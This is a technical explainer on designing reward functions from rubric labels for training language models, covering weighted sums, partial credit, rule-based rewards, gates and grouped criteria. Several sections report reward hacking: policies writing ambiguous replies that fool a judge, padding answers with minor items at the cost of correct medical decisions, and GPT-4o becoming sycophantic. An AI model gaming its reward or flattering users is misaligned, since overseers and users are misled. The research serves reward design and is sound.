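### Partial credit and hedged answers

Some rewards include a label for partly correct answers. If the policy can reliably earn partial credit, it should attempt a full answer only when its chance of success is above (partial − wrong)/(correct − wrong). With values of +1 for correct, +0.5 for partly correct and −1 for wrong, that threshold is 75%. Without the partial label, and with 0 for declining, it would be 50%. Partial credit therefore encourages the policy to give partly correct replies instead of declining or attempting full answers it is less likely to get right.

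A judge can create the same incentive by accident. Gao and colleagues found that when a single language model had to label each reply correct, wrong or declined, the policy learned to write ambiguous replies. The judge could label such a reply correct if it contained the right answer and declined if it didn't. The reply then earns +1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, for an average of q. A plain answer earns 2q − 1 on average and declining earns 0, so the ambiguous reply is at least as good as either for any q.

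They closed this loophole by having a program first search each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" and label any reply that contains one as declined. The judge then decides only whether the remaining replies are correct. A correct guess that includes "I don't know" now loses the reward for a correct answer.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking* describes a visual-safety reward with partial credit. A reply scores +2 if it is grounded in the image, +0.5 if it is partly grounded and −2 if it is not grounded, while a refusal scores 0. A policy that can always write a partly grounded reply should attempt a fully grounded one only if its chance of success is above 62.5%. Even if attempts at a partly grounded reply sometimes fail and score −2, they have a higher expected reward than a refusal as long as they fail less than 20% of the time. When the policy is uncertain, these values therefore favor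 a vague reply about the image over an admission that it cannot tell.

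## Adding labels together with weights

A rubric asks a judge several yes/no questions about one response, and the reward mapping has to combine the answers. Most designers use a weighted sum. Each criterion i has a weight w_i, and its verdict s_i is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

R = Σ w_i·s_i / Σ w_i

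A medical rubric might give 5 points for sending the patient to emergency care, 3 for asking about other medicines and 2 for explaining the warning signs. A reply that does the first two earns 8 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.8. Dividing by the total makes rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weight. The division changes nothing under GRPO, because all responses to a prompt share the same rubric and therefore the same divisor.

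Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used language models to write a rubric for each prompt and to mark every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. One important and one optional criterion therefore count as much together as one essential criterion.

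### Criteria that describe faults

Some criteria describe faults, such as recommending a test the patient does not need, and have negative weights. Including those weights in the denominator would make it smaller as the penalties grew, so designers usually divide by the positive weights alone. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses this version and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1:

R = clip(Σ w_i·s_i / Σ_{w_i>0} w_i, 0, 1)

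*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead gives credit for every fault avoided and divides the total by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The table shows both rules applied to the medical rubric, with a weight of −4 added for a needless test.

| Reply | Sum before clipping | Sum after clipping | Credit for avoided faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns the 5 and the 3, no needless test | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
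| Earns the 5 and the 3, needless test | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Empty reply | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Earns only the 3, needless test | −0.1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Earns nothing, needless test | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping gives the last three replies the same reward. Once a reply is at 0, further faults don't lower its reward, and GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every reply is at 0. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same denominator without the clip, so its rewards can fall below zero.

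Crediting avoided faults gives the empty reply a reward of 0.29, but this does not in itself encourage silence, because GRPO computes the same advantages from this reward as from the unclipped sum. If P is the total positive weight and N is the total size of the negative weights, the reward equals (P × unclipped sum + N)/(P + N). For any one prompt, that is the unclipped sum rescaled and shifted.

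Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by wording each pitfall as something to avoid, such as "The response avoids misinformation", and adding points when the response complies. This requires consistent wording, but two example pitfalls from their datasets are worded in opposite ways. One, for a question about acid levels in the blood, begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes a fault. The other, for a chemistry question, says that the answer must not make a certain false assumption, which describes good behaviour. Both are listed with a weight of −1. Using negative weights for both would penalise the good chemistry answer, while using positive weights would reward the medical answer for leaving out the risks.

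### One score for the whole checklist

Gunjal and colleagues tested an alternative in which the judge sees the prompt, the response and the full rubric, and gives one rating from 1 to 10. They rescale this rating to between 0 and 1. No one has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can let one serious failure outweigh everything else. However, the designer can no longer calculate how much each criterion contributes to the reward. The judge's instructions are only to consider the criteria together and to give lower ratings to responses that violate several of them.

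Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the resulting policies on GPQA and HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The whole-checklist rating did better overall than the fixed weighted sum. HealthBench computes its scores as a weighted sum, which should have favoured the policy trained on one. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret and control, but hard to tune and sometimes brittle.

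Both methods used rubrics written for each prompt. Training with the same four generic criteria for every prompt produced a worse policy, because such criteria leave out what a particular question requires.

A second experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. Every rubric reward in it was a single rating based on the whole checklist, so the experiment measures the value of having a rubric but doesn't show how best to combine the criteria.

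| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric, no reference answer used in writing it | 32.0% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The importance labels contributed little. In a related test, the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%, and removing the labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues give no error margins for their scores, so this 1.6-point gain may be noise. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. They suggest that model-written pitfalls are not specific enough to catch real failures. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed.

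GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in training and also graded the policies on HealthBench, so some of the HealthBench gains may reflect what that model tends to score highly. GPQA largely avoids this problem because it is a multiple-choice test. The relative improvement over rating without a rubric was smaller on GPQA, at up to 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

### How minor criteria make up for a missed decision

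Under a weighted sum, a reply can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting minor ones, if their combined weight is large enough. This effect is called compensation. Suppose the right decision about emergency care has a weight of 5, and each of ten minor items, such as a reminder to drink water, has a weight of 1. A reply with the right decision and two minor items scores 7/15. A reply that misses the decision but includes nine minor items scores 9/15, so training favours it.

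Let W be the weight of the decision. The first reply scores higher when W + 2 is more than 9, so any weight above 7 reverses the ranking of this pair. To rule out compensation altogether, W must be above 10, so that the decision outweighs all ten minor items combined.

| Weight of the decision | Decision and two minor items | Nine minor items, no decision | Decision alone | All ten minor items, no decision |
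|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

In general, a critical criterion must outweigh all the lesser ones combined. The smallest whole-number weights that give every criterion this priority over those below it are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a rubric with 30 criteria would need a top weight of about 537 million.

Even a weight of 11 only ensures that any single reply with the right decision outscores any single reply without it. A policy maximises its average reward, and it may be unable to include many minor items while still getting the decision right every time. Suppose its short replies always contain the right decision and two minor items, for an average of 13 points out of 21. Its long replies contain nine minor items but get the decision right only 40% of the time, for an average of 11 × 0.4 + 9 = 13.4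 points. The policy therefore gets a higher average reward by writing long replies, even though 60% of them get the decision wrong.

Credit for all seven extra items can make up for a drop of as much as 7/W in the policy's chance of making the right decision. To limit that drop to 5 percentage points, W would have to be 140. Each extra item would then be worth less than 1% of the total, too little to teach the policy much. Nearly all of the reward would also depend on the judge's verdict on the decision, so a judge that wrongly credited it would do more damage.

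*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured these incentives by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring the edited versions with a weighted sum. On a 100-point scale, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, which is no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

The study also tested whether changing the weights would help. It tripled the weights of critical criteria, set those for formatting and duplicates to zero, and gave needless tests a weight of −1. On doctors' criteria that were never part of the training reward, Qwen3-4B scored 54.1 before training, 26.0 after training with the original weights, and 25.3 after training with the new ones.

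The size of the rubrics may explain why the new weights failed. A typical rubric had 20 to 30 criteria, and 13.5% of all criteria were critical. If the original weights were roughly equal, a critical criterion in a rubric of 25 now had a weight of 3, while the ordinary criteria together had a weight of about 16. Tripling the weight was not enough, but the experiment did not test weights large enough to prevent ordinary criteria from making up for a failed critical one. Changing how the criteria combine did help, as the next section describes.

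### Fitting the weights to a ranking

A designer can also decide which replies should rank above which and calculate weights that produce that order. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used this approach at OpenAI to control when and how a model refuses requests. DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow (2022) used a model trained to estimate the probability that a reply broke a rule. It relied on more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations, and its developers did not fit the combined reward to a ranking.

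Mu and colleagues divide the desired behaviour into 21 propositions, which are short true-or-false statements about a reply, such as that it contains an apology, criticises the user or contains disallowed content. Whether a proposition is desirable depends on the request. If the user asks for criminal advice, the model should apologise briefly and say that it cannot help. If the user mentions self-harm, it should respond with sympathy and encourage them to seek help. If the request is safe, it should comply.

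A language model called the grader answers "yes" or "no" to each proposition, and its probability of "yes" becomes a feature, a number used to compute the reward. Mu and colleagues observed that models were more accurate on narrow questions like these than when rating a reply against a long policy. Average accuracy was 93.6% for the largest grader they tested and 43.8% for the smallest.

They also define five classes of reply: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical and disallowed. To estimate the probability of each class, they multiply the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then rescale so that the five sum to 1. For example, suppose an ideal refusal must apologise, state that the model cannot help and avoid judging the user. If the probabilities for a reply are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, their product is 0.68. If the last probability falls to 0.1, the product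 falls to 0.09, even though the other two are still high. The class probabilities enter the weighted sum as extra features, so some of its terms are high only when several conditions hold together.

The total reward adds these features to the score of a preference model trained only on helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i·φ_i,

where φ_i is feature i and w_i is its weight. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the type of response the request calls for.

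#### How the fit works

For each prompt, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four replies of different quality. For a harmful request, these could be an ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as judgemental language, and a reply with the disallowed content. The rules determine the correct order, so people did not need to rank them. For every pair in which reply a should rank above reply b, the fit minimises the hinge loss:

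max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

If an ideal refusal has a total reward of 2.0 and a judgemental one has 1.4, the loss is 1 + 1.4 − 2.0 = 0.4. The fit then shifts the weights to widen the gap, and the loss reaches zero once the ideal refusal scores at least 1 point higher. About 300 prompts for each type of response were enough, and the calculation takes a few minutes on a laptop. Humans labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

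The weights are fitted with the helpfulness score included in the total, so they can correct the score's biases. On harmful requests, the helpfulness score alone did not separate ideal refusals from disallowed content. With the fitted rules added, the ideal reply lost only 0.3% of its comparisons on requests that called for a firm refusal, 0.5% on self-harm requests and 1.5% on safe requests.

However, the fit covers only the kinds of reply in its dataset. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so the rules can add or subtract only a limited amount, while the helpfulness score has no upper limit. With a high enough helpfulness score, a reply that breaks a rule could still get a higher total reward than one that doesn't, and reinforcement learning may find replies with higher helpfulness scores than any in the dataset.

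#### Results against human safety data

Mu and colleagues compared three policies trained with PPO. The first used only helpfulness data. The second also used safety data from experienced annotators, who rated four replies to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The third used the rule-based reward. Researchers from the team judged the replies without knowing which policy had written them, on 283 safe requests and 70 that should be refused. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

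| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based policy had the best balance when both goals were weighted equally, but the policy trained with human safety data was the safest. It was also the safest on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2, an independent classifier, classified 98.8% of its replies as safe, compared with 95.2% for the rule-based policy and 85.7% for the helpfulness-only policy. A designer who considers one harmful reply worse than several needless refusals might therefore prefer the human data.

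The policy trained on human data also had to be fixed before the comparison, because its first version refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the annotated data for safe requests included a refusal as a bad example, so the preference model scored refusals almost as high as helpful replies. The researchers added more examples of bad refusals and retrained. The rule-based reward doesn't depend on such examples because it penalises needless refusals directly.

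Mu and colleagues also compared the fitted weights with weights set by hand for the five classes: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable, −1/3 for both unacceptable and illogical, and −1 for disallowed. They tried these values both unscaled and multiplied by ten. The results below are for a smaller policy.

| Weights | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
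|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

(The published table appears to have the headings of the first two measures swapped. The order here follows the paper's description of the results.)

Multiplying the weights by ten leaves their ratios unchanged but gives the rules more influence relative to the helpfulness score. This change made the policy safer, more likely to refuse safe requests and much better at following the preferred style. Weights that look sensible within a rubric can therefore be far too small when the rubric's score is added to another reward.

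### Adding separate reward signals

The same problem arises whenever a designer adds several reward signals. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train reasoning models on harmful prompts with

R = R_assess + α1·R_harmless + α2·R_consistent + α3·R_useful.

The four terms measure whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of malicious content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer gives constructive advice. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a reply with malicious content can score up to 1 + α2 + α3 from the other three terms, while a harmless reply gets at least α1. The sum is therefore certain to rank every harmless reply above every malicious one only if α1 > 1 + α2 + α3.

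Adding a new signal can also change which reply gets the higher total reward, even if the old signal's weight stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and a second signal, based on users' approval, scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the second has a weight of 0.3, the candid reply leads by 0.4. If the second weight is raised to 0.6, the flattering reply leads by 0.2.

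OpenAI has described a possible case of this in a released model. The company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025, and this version was clearly more sycophantic than the one before. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

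OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

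The company released the update after its offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy specifically.

OpenAI added the user-feedback signal and later judged that the combined changes had weakened its main signal, but its account does not show that the feedback signal alone caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published neither the weights nor the formula that combined the signals. It also reported no training run with the other changes but without the feedback signal, which would be needed to isolate that signal's effect.

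It is also unclear from the account whether the weight or the label was the main problem. A thumbs-up can correctly record that a user liked a reply without showing that the reply served the user well. Lowering the weight might have been enough if it was too high, but if user approval was the wrong thing to measure, a lower weight would only have reduced the pressure towards flattery. OpenAI would then also have needed a signal that tracked users' longer-term interests.

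## Gates, vetoes and criteria that must hold together

A gate cancels or caps the reward when a response fails a chosen condition, whatever else the response achieves. In the emergency-care example, a short reply with the right decision and two minor items scored 7/15 under a weighted sum, and a padded reply with nine minor items but no decision scored 9/15. If the designer multiplies the sum by the verdict on the decision (1 or 0), the short reply keeps its 7/15, and the padded reply drops to 0 no matter how small the decision's weight is.

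The gate ranks these two replies correctly because minor items can no longer make up for a wrong decision. But a policy maximises its average reward, so it can still gain by risking a wrong decision to collect more minor items. Suppose its long replies always contain nine minor items and get the decision right with probability q. They earn 14q/15 on average, so they beat the short replies whenever q is above 50%. With a weight of W on the decision, the break-even point is (W + 2)/(W + 9), so raising W to 11 raises it to 65%. To stop the policy from giving up more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on the decision, W would have to be 131, only slightly less than the 140 that a plain sum needs.

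### Switching between two scores

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early reward that switches between two models, one scoring safety and the other helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the safety score if Meta tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if the safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise it is the helpfulness score. Meta then converted the chosen score to log-odds and standardised it, to stabilise training and balance the reward against the KL penalty.

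Helpfulness has no effect on the reward for tagged prompts, and safety affects the reward for other prompts only when the safety score is below the threshold. In Meta's safety tests, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. The other 45% would earn a reward for helpfulness alone if they answered untagged prompts.

The switch also puts two different quantities on one scale. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe reply with a safety score of 0.14 gets a higher reward than a safe but useless reply with a helpfulness score of 0.05, because the switch uses each score directly as the reward. A gate that gave every reply below the threshold the lowest possible reward would prevent this.

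### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that OpenAI used in the safety training of GPT-5:

r = h × s.

The safety score s is 1 for a reply that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

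The table applies this rule to the burglary question with invented scores, and compares it with a plain average.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for breaking in | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Refusal that suggests calling a locksmith | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Protective reply | 0.70 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Protective reply with some risky detail | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

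A small increase in helpfulness raises the product by s times that increase, so a clearly unsafe reply gains nothing by being more useful. The flat refusal also scores close to 0. If its helpfulness were exactly 0, it would tie with the break-in instructions, so the credit for indirect helpfulness is essential to keep refusals scoring above dangerous answers.

Multiplication acts as a strict gate only when s is 0. The reply with some risky detail beats the fully safe one, since its extra helpfulness outweighs a mild violation. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the safety model grades borderline replies. (The logarithm of the product is a sum of logarithms, so the rule resembles the log-sigmoid sum for preference scores.)

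Yuan and colleagues compared two models built similarly to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture and the same amount of safety training. One was trained with safe completion, the other on when to refuse. External reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model in 30%. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer replies with the worst safety rating.

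Helpfulness scores from an automated grader rose most on openly malicious prompts, by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale, because explanations and alternatives replaced bare refusals. The grader also flagged slightly more violations on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think most were of low severity.

The models also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, so the comparison supports the method as a whole but does not show that multiplying the scores works better than adding them.

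### Vetoes and essential criteria

A veto is a check that overrides the ordinary scoring when a response fails it. Its effect depends on how much of the reward it can override. In *OG-Rank*, Singh, Barrett and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Oracle to rank possible medical orders, such as tests and prescriptions. A judge runs yes/no checks under five headings, and each heading gets a score from −3 to 3. Failing a veto check, such as one for catastrophic safety problems, sets that heading to −3. The total is a weighted sum, with weights of 3 for the decision, 2 for safety, and 1.5 each for clinical validity, specificity and format.

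A perfect answer totals 28.5. An answer that fails the safety veto but passes everything else totals 16.5, while one that gets every decision check wrong and passes everything else totals 10.5. A catastrophic safety failure therefore lowers the total less than a wrong decision does. Because the veto covers only one heading, it works as a large fixed deduction that points from other headings can offset.

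Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply a gate to the whole reward. Their method, RLR3, trains models that answer questions about images. It marks each criterion as essential or additional and scores it from 0 to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of all the criteria, except that it becomes 0 if either of these holds:

- at least one essential criterion scores below 0.5;
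- at least two essential criteria score 0.5 or more but less than 1.

A response can therefore still earn a reward if it only partly satisfies one essential criterion, but not if it only partly satisfies two. With essential scores of 1 and 0.5, it keeps its full weighted sum, including credit for additional criteria, but with 0.5 and 0.5 it gets nothing. A separate gate sets the reward to 0 for faults such as endless repetition or mixing languages.

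Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores across the group of sampled responses before applying the gate, because a program that measures text similarity may score a response above 0.9 whether it has one mistake or ten. A threshold keeps a group of uniformly bad responses from reaching full marks. However, stretching can make whether a response passes the gate depend on the other responses in the group. With a threshold of 0.5 and raw scores of 0.4, 0.65 and 1, the middle response drops to 0.42 and fails. If the lowest response had scored 0.5 instead, the middle one would have stayed at 0.65 and kept its reward.

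Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and compared RLR3 with a reward that checks only the final answer. The scores are averages over 15 benchmarks.

| Training data | Before training | Final answer only | RLR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 73.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 73.5 | 77.4 | 78.2 |

RLR3 improved on the simpler reward by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The comparison changed the criteria, the judging, the stretching and the gate together, so the gate could account for anywhere from none to most of this gain. The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint by its average on these same benchmarks, which probably raises both methods' scores.

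### When a wrong label cancels a good answer

One label that wrongly fails a good response removes 4% of its reward under a weighted sum of 25 equal criteria, but all of it under a strict gate. If each label is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a perfect response passes a gate with three conditions 86% of the time. The pass rate falls to 66% with eight conditions and 28% with 25.

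The judge in RLR3 comes close to this pattern. Responses had about three criteria each, and the judge scored 95.0% of individual criteria correctly but scored every criterion correctly on only 87.3% of responses.

A label that wrongly passes an essential criterion also does more damage under a gate, because it lets the response receive credit for everything else. To reduce such errors, Yu and colleagues use a program to check every criterion that a program can check, about 61% of those in their judge's training data. A language model copies the relevant value out of the response, without seeing the correct answer or the image, and the program compares that value with the correct answer. For the remaining criteria, the language model sees a reference text, but not the image, and awards the credit itself. On responses with no final answer, the false-positive rate was 11.5% with the program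 and 15.1% without it. On responses written to fool the judge, the rate was still 18.0% with the program.

#### Discounting instead of cancelling

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer gate for criteria that depend on one another. For example, it makes sense to credit a response for using evidence well only if its facts are right, and to penalize it for leaving out a warning about medical uncertainty only if it gives medical advice. Before training, a language model reads each prompt and its rubric and links each condition to the criteria that depend on it.

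Each link has a retention factor λ, which is the share of the dependent criterion's credit or penalty that remains if the condition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. If the judge gives criterion i a probability p_i, its adjusted probability is

q_i = p_i × Π [q_j + (1 − q_j)·λ_j],

where the product runs over the conditions j on which it depends. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities. Setting every λ to 1 gives the plain sum, and setting every λ to 0 with yes/no verdicts gives a hard gate.

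Suppose the judge gives "uses evidence well" a probability of 0.9 and its strong prerequisite, "facts are right", a probability of 0.4. A hard gate cancels the credit, while the formula leaves 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.47. If the prerequisite's probability were 0.6 instead, the hard gate would allow the full 0.9 and the formula 0.61. This small change in probability moves the hard-gated credit by 0.9 and the discounted credit by 0.14.

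Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, three times for each reward, and had a larger judge score the results. The averages cover HealthBench and two benchmarks for writing and legal reasoning.

| Reward | HealthBench, Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B | Average, Qwen | Average, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 54.6 | 53.0 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
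| Soft discounts | 62.9 | 62.5 | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gates used the same links as the discounts but did worse than ignoring the links. This is the most direct evidence that strict gates can do more harm than good when labels are noisy. In 300 human-labelled cases, the hard gates kept only 23% of the credit that should have survived, while the discounts kept 65%. The discounts also cut undeserved credit or penalty from 0.082 to 0.010 of a rubric's positive weight.

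With randomly drawn links, Qwen scored 55.8 on HealthBench, slightly below the plain sum, so the gain depends on choosing the right links. Part of the gain came from clearer criteria. When Lv and colleagues wrote the conditions into the text of each criterion and kept the weighted sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 with the discounts.

Annotators judged 91.7% of 180 sampled links valid, but did not look for links the model had missed. The method also can't represent alternatives, such as two treatments when a response should recommend only one.

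### Groups that must hold together

In September 2026, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposed ProRubric, which applies gates to groups of criteria instead of linking criteria one by one. A language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups. Each group follows a stage of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies or choosing tests, and counts only if all its criteria hold.

Let q_i be 1 if the response complies with criterion i, either by meeting a desirable criterion or by avoiding a fault, and 0 otherwise. For group k, the verdict s_k and the weight W_k are

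s_k = Π q_i and W_k = Σ |w_i|,

with both taken over the criteria in the group. The reward is

R = Σ W_k·s_k / Σ W_k.

One training prompt comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts its 32 criteria, which have a total weight of 233, into recognising the emergency (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Meeting some criteria in a group cannot make up for missing others in the same group, but a response that fails to recognise the emergency can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%, from the other groups.

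#### How grouping changes the incentive

Suppose criterion i holds with probability p_i, independently of the others. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is Σ w_i·p_i / Σ w_i. Raising p_i slightly adds w_i / Σ w_i times the increase, whatever the other probabilities are. Under grouping, the expected verdict on a group is the product of its probabilities. Differentiating with respect to p_i removes p_i and leaves the product of the others:

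∂E[R]/∂p_i = (W_k / Σ W) × Π_{j≠i} p_j.

Suppose a group has 30% of the total weight and three equal criteria: a decision about emergency care, which the policy gets right 40% of the time, and two reminders, each of which it includes 90% of the time. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward rises at a rate of 0.10 with the probability of meeting each criterion. If the group earns reward only when all three are met, the rate is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.24 for the decision and 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.11 for each reminder. Grouping always puts the largest incentive on the criterion that the policy fails most often. But if the policy met each criterion only 10% of the time, the rate would be 0.003 for each, and improving any one of them would add almost no reward.

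The derivation describes the objective but does not prove what policies will learn in training. It implies that policies should be quickest to complete groups that are only one criterion short. Policies did show this pattern, but they also showed it under the weighted sum, so it does not confirm that grouping was the cause.

#### Failure clauses

Grouping criteria does not penalize faults that no criterion mentions, such as a needless test or an emergency referral buried in text. ProRubric therefore rewrites each group as a short description ending with a failure clause, which names something that fails the whole group. In the car-accident example, presenting the situation as non-urgent fails the emergency group. The judge returns a single verdict on the description, so there are no separate labels to multiply.

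Before training, the study scored the edited clinical answers from the previous section under all three rewards. The table gives the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an extra item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
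| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping removed the reward for naming an item, and the failure clauses penalized the needless test. But deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points even under ProRubric, possibly because many of the original answers had already failed the group that contained the advice, so deleting it could not lower their score on that group. An answer that drops the advice and names an extra item would gain about 6 points under the weighted sum and score about the same as before under ProRubric.

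#### Results in medicine

The study trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps with GRPO and averaged each result over three random seeds. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both scores.

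| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole-checklist score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the 28-point loss of appropriateness, so this part of the loss came from the aggregation. ProRubric recovered slightly more and also raised coverage.

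The case for strict gates is weaker. Partial credit, with four levels per group, did as well as requiring every criterion to hold, and so did a single 1-to-10 rating of the whole checklist, without groups. None of these methods scores each criterion separately and adds up the results, and in medicine that seems to matter more than whether the criteria must hold jointly. Results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter model, where appropriateness was 29.5 under the weighted sum, 45.8 under ProRubric and 47.6 under the whole-checklist rating.

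None of these rewards restored the untrained model's appropriateness. In a repeat of the 4B runs, the weighted sum reduced it from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50 but fell to 35.3 by the end. Credit still adds up across groups, so longer answers still get more reward. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 11,700 under the weighted sum and 3,000 before training. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the weighted-sum policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, while ProRubric's policy met both with 5,277 characters.

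Supervised training on high-scoring example answers, without reinforcement learning, reached an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric. It performed worse on some tests outside its domain; for example, the 8B model dropped 12 points on graduate-level science questions. But for medical advice alone, it beat every rubric reward in the study.

#### Length, weights and the KL penalty

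The study tested whether something other than the aggregation caused the collapse. Halving the maximum response length made the weighted-sum policy's answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1 and coverage fell to 30.4. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help either, as the previous section described.

The length control shows that moderate shortening does not fix the problem, but much shorter answers might. The shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's length. Every run with a KL penalty whose answers averaged under 5,000 characters had an appropriateness of at least 48. But those policies had also stayed closer to the starting model in other ways, so the runs can't separate the two effects.

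The next table shows the effect of the KL penalty, with appropriateness before the slash and coverage after it.

| β | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
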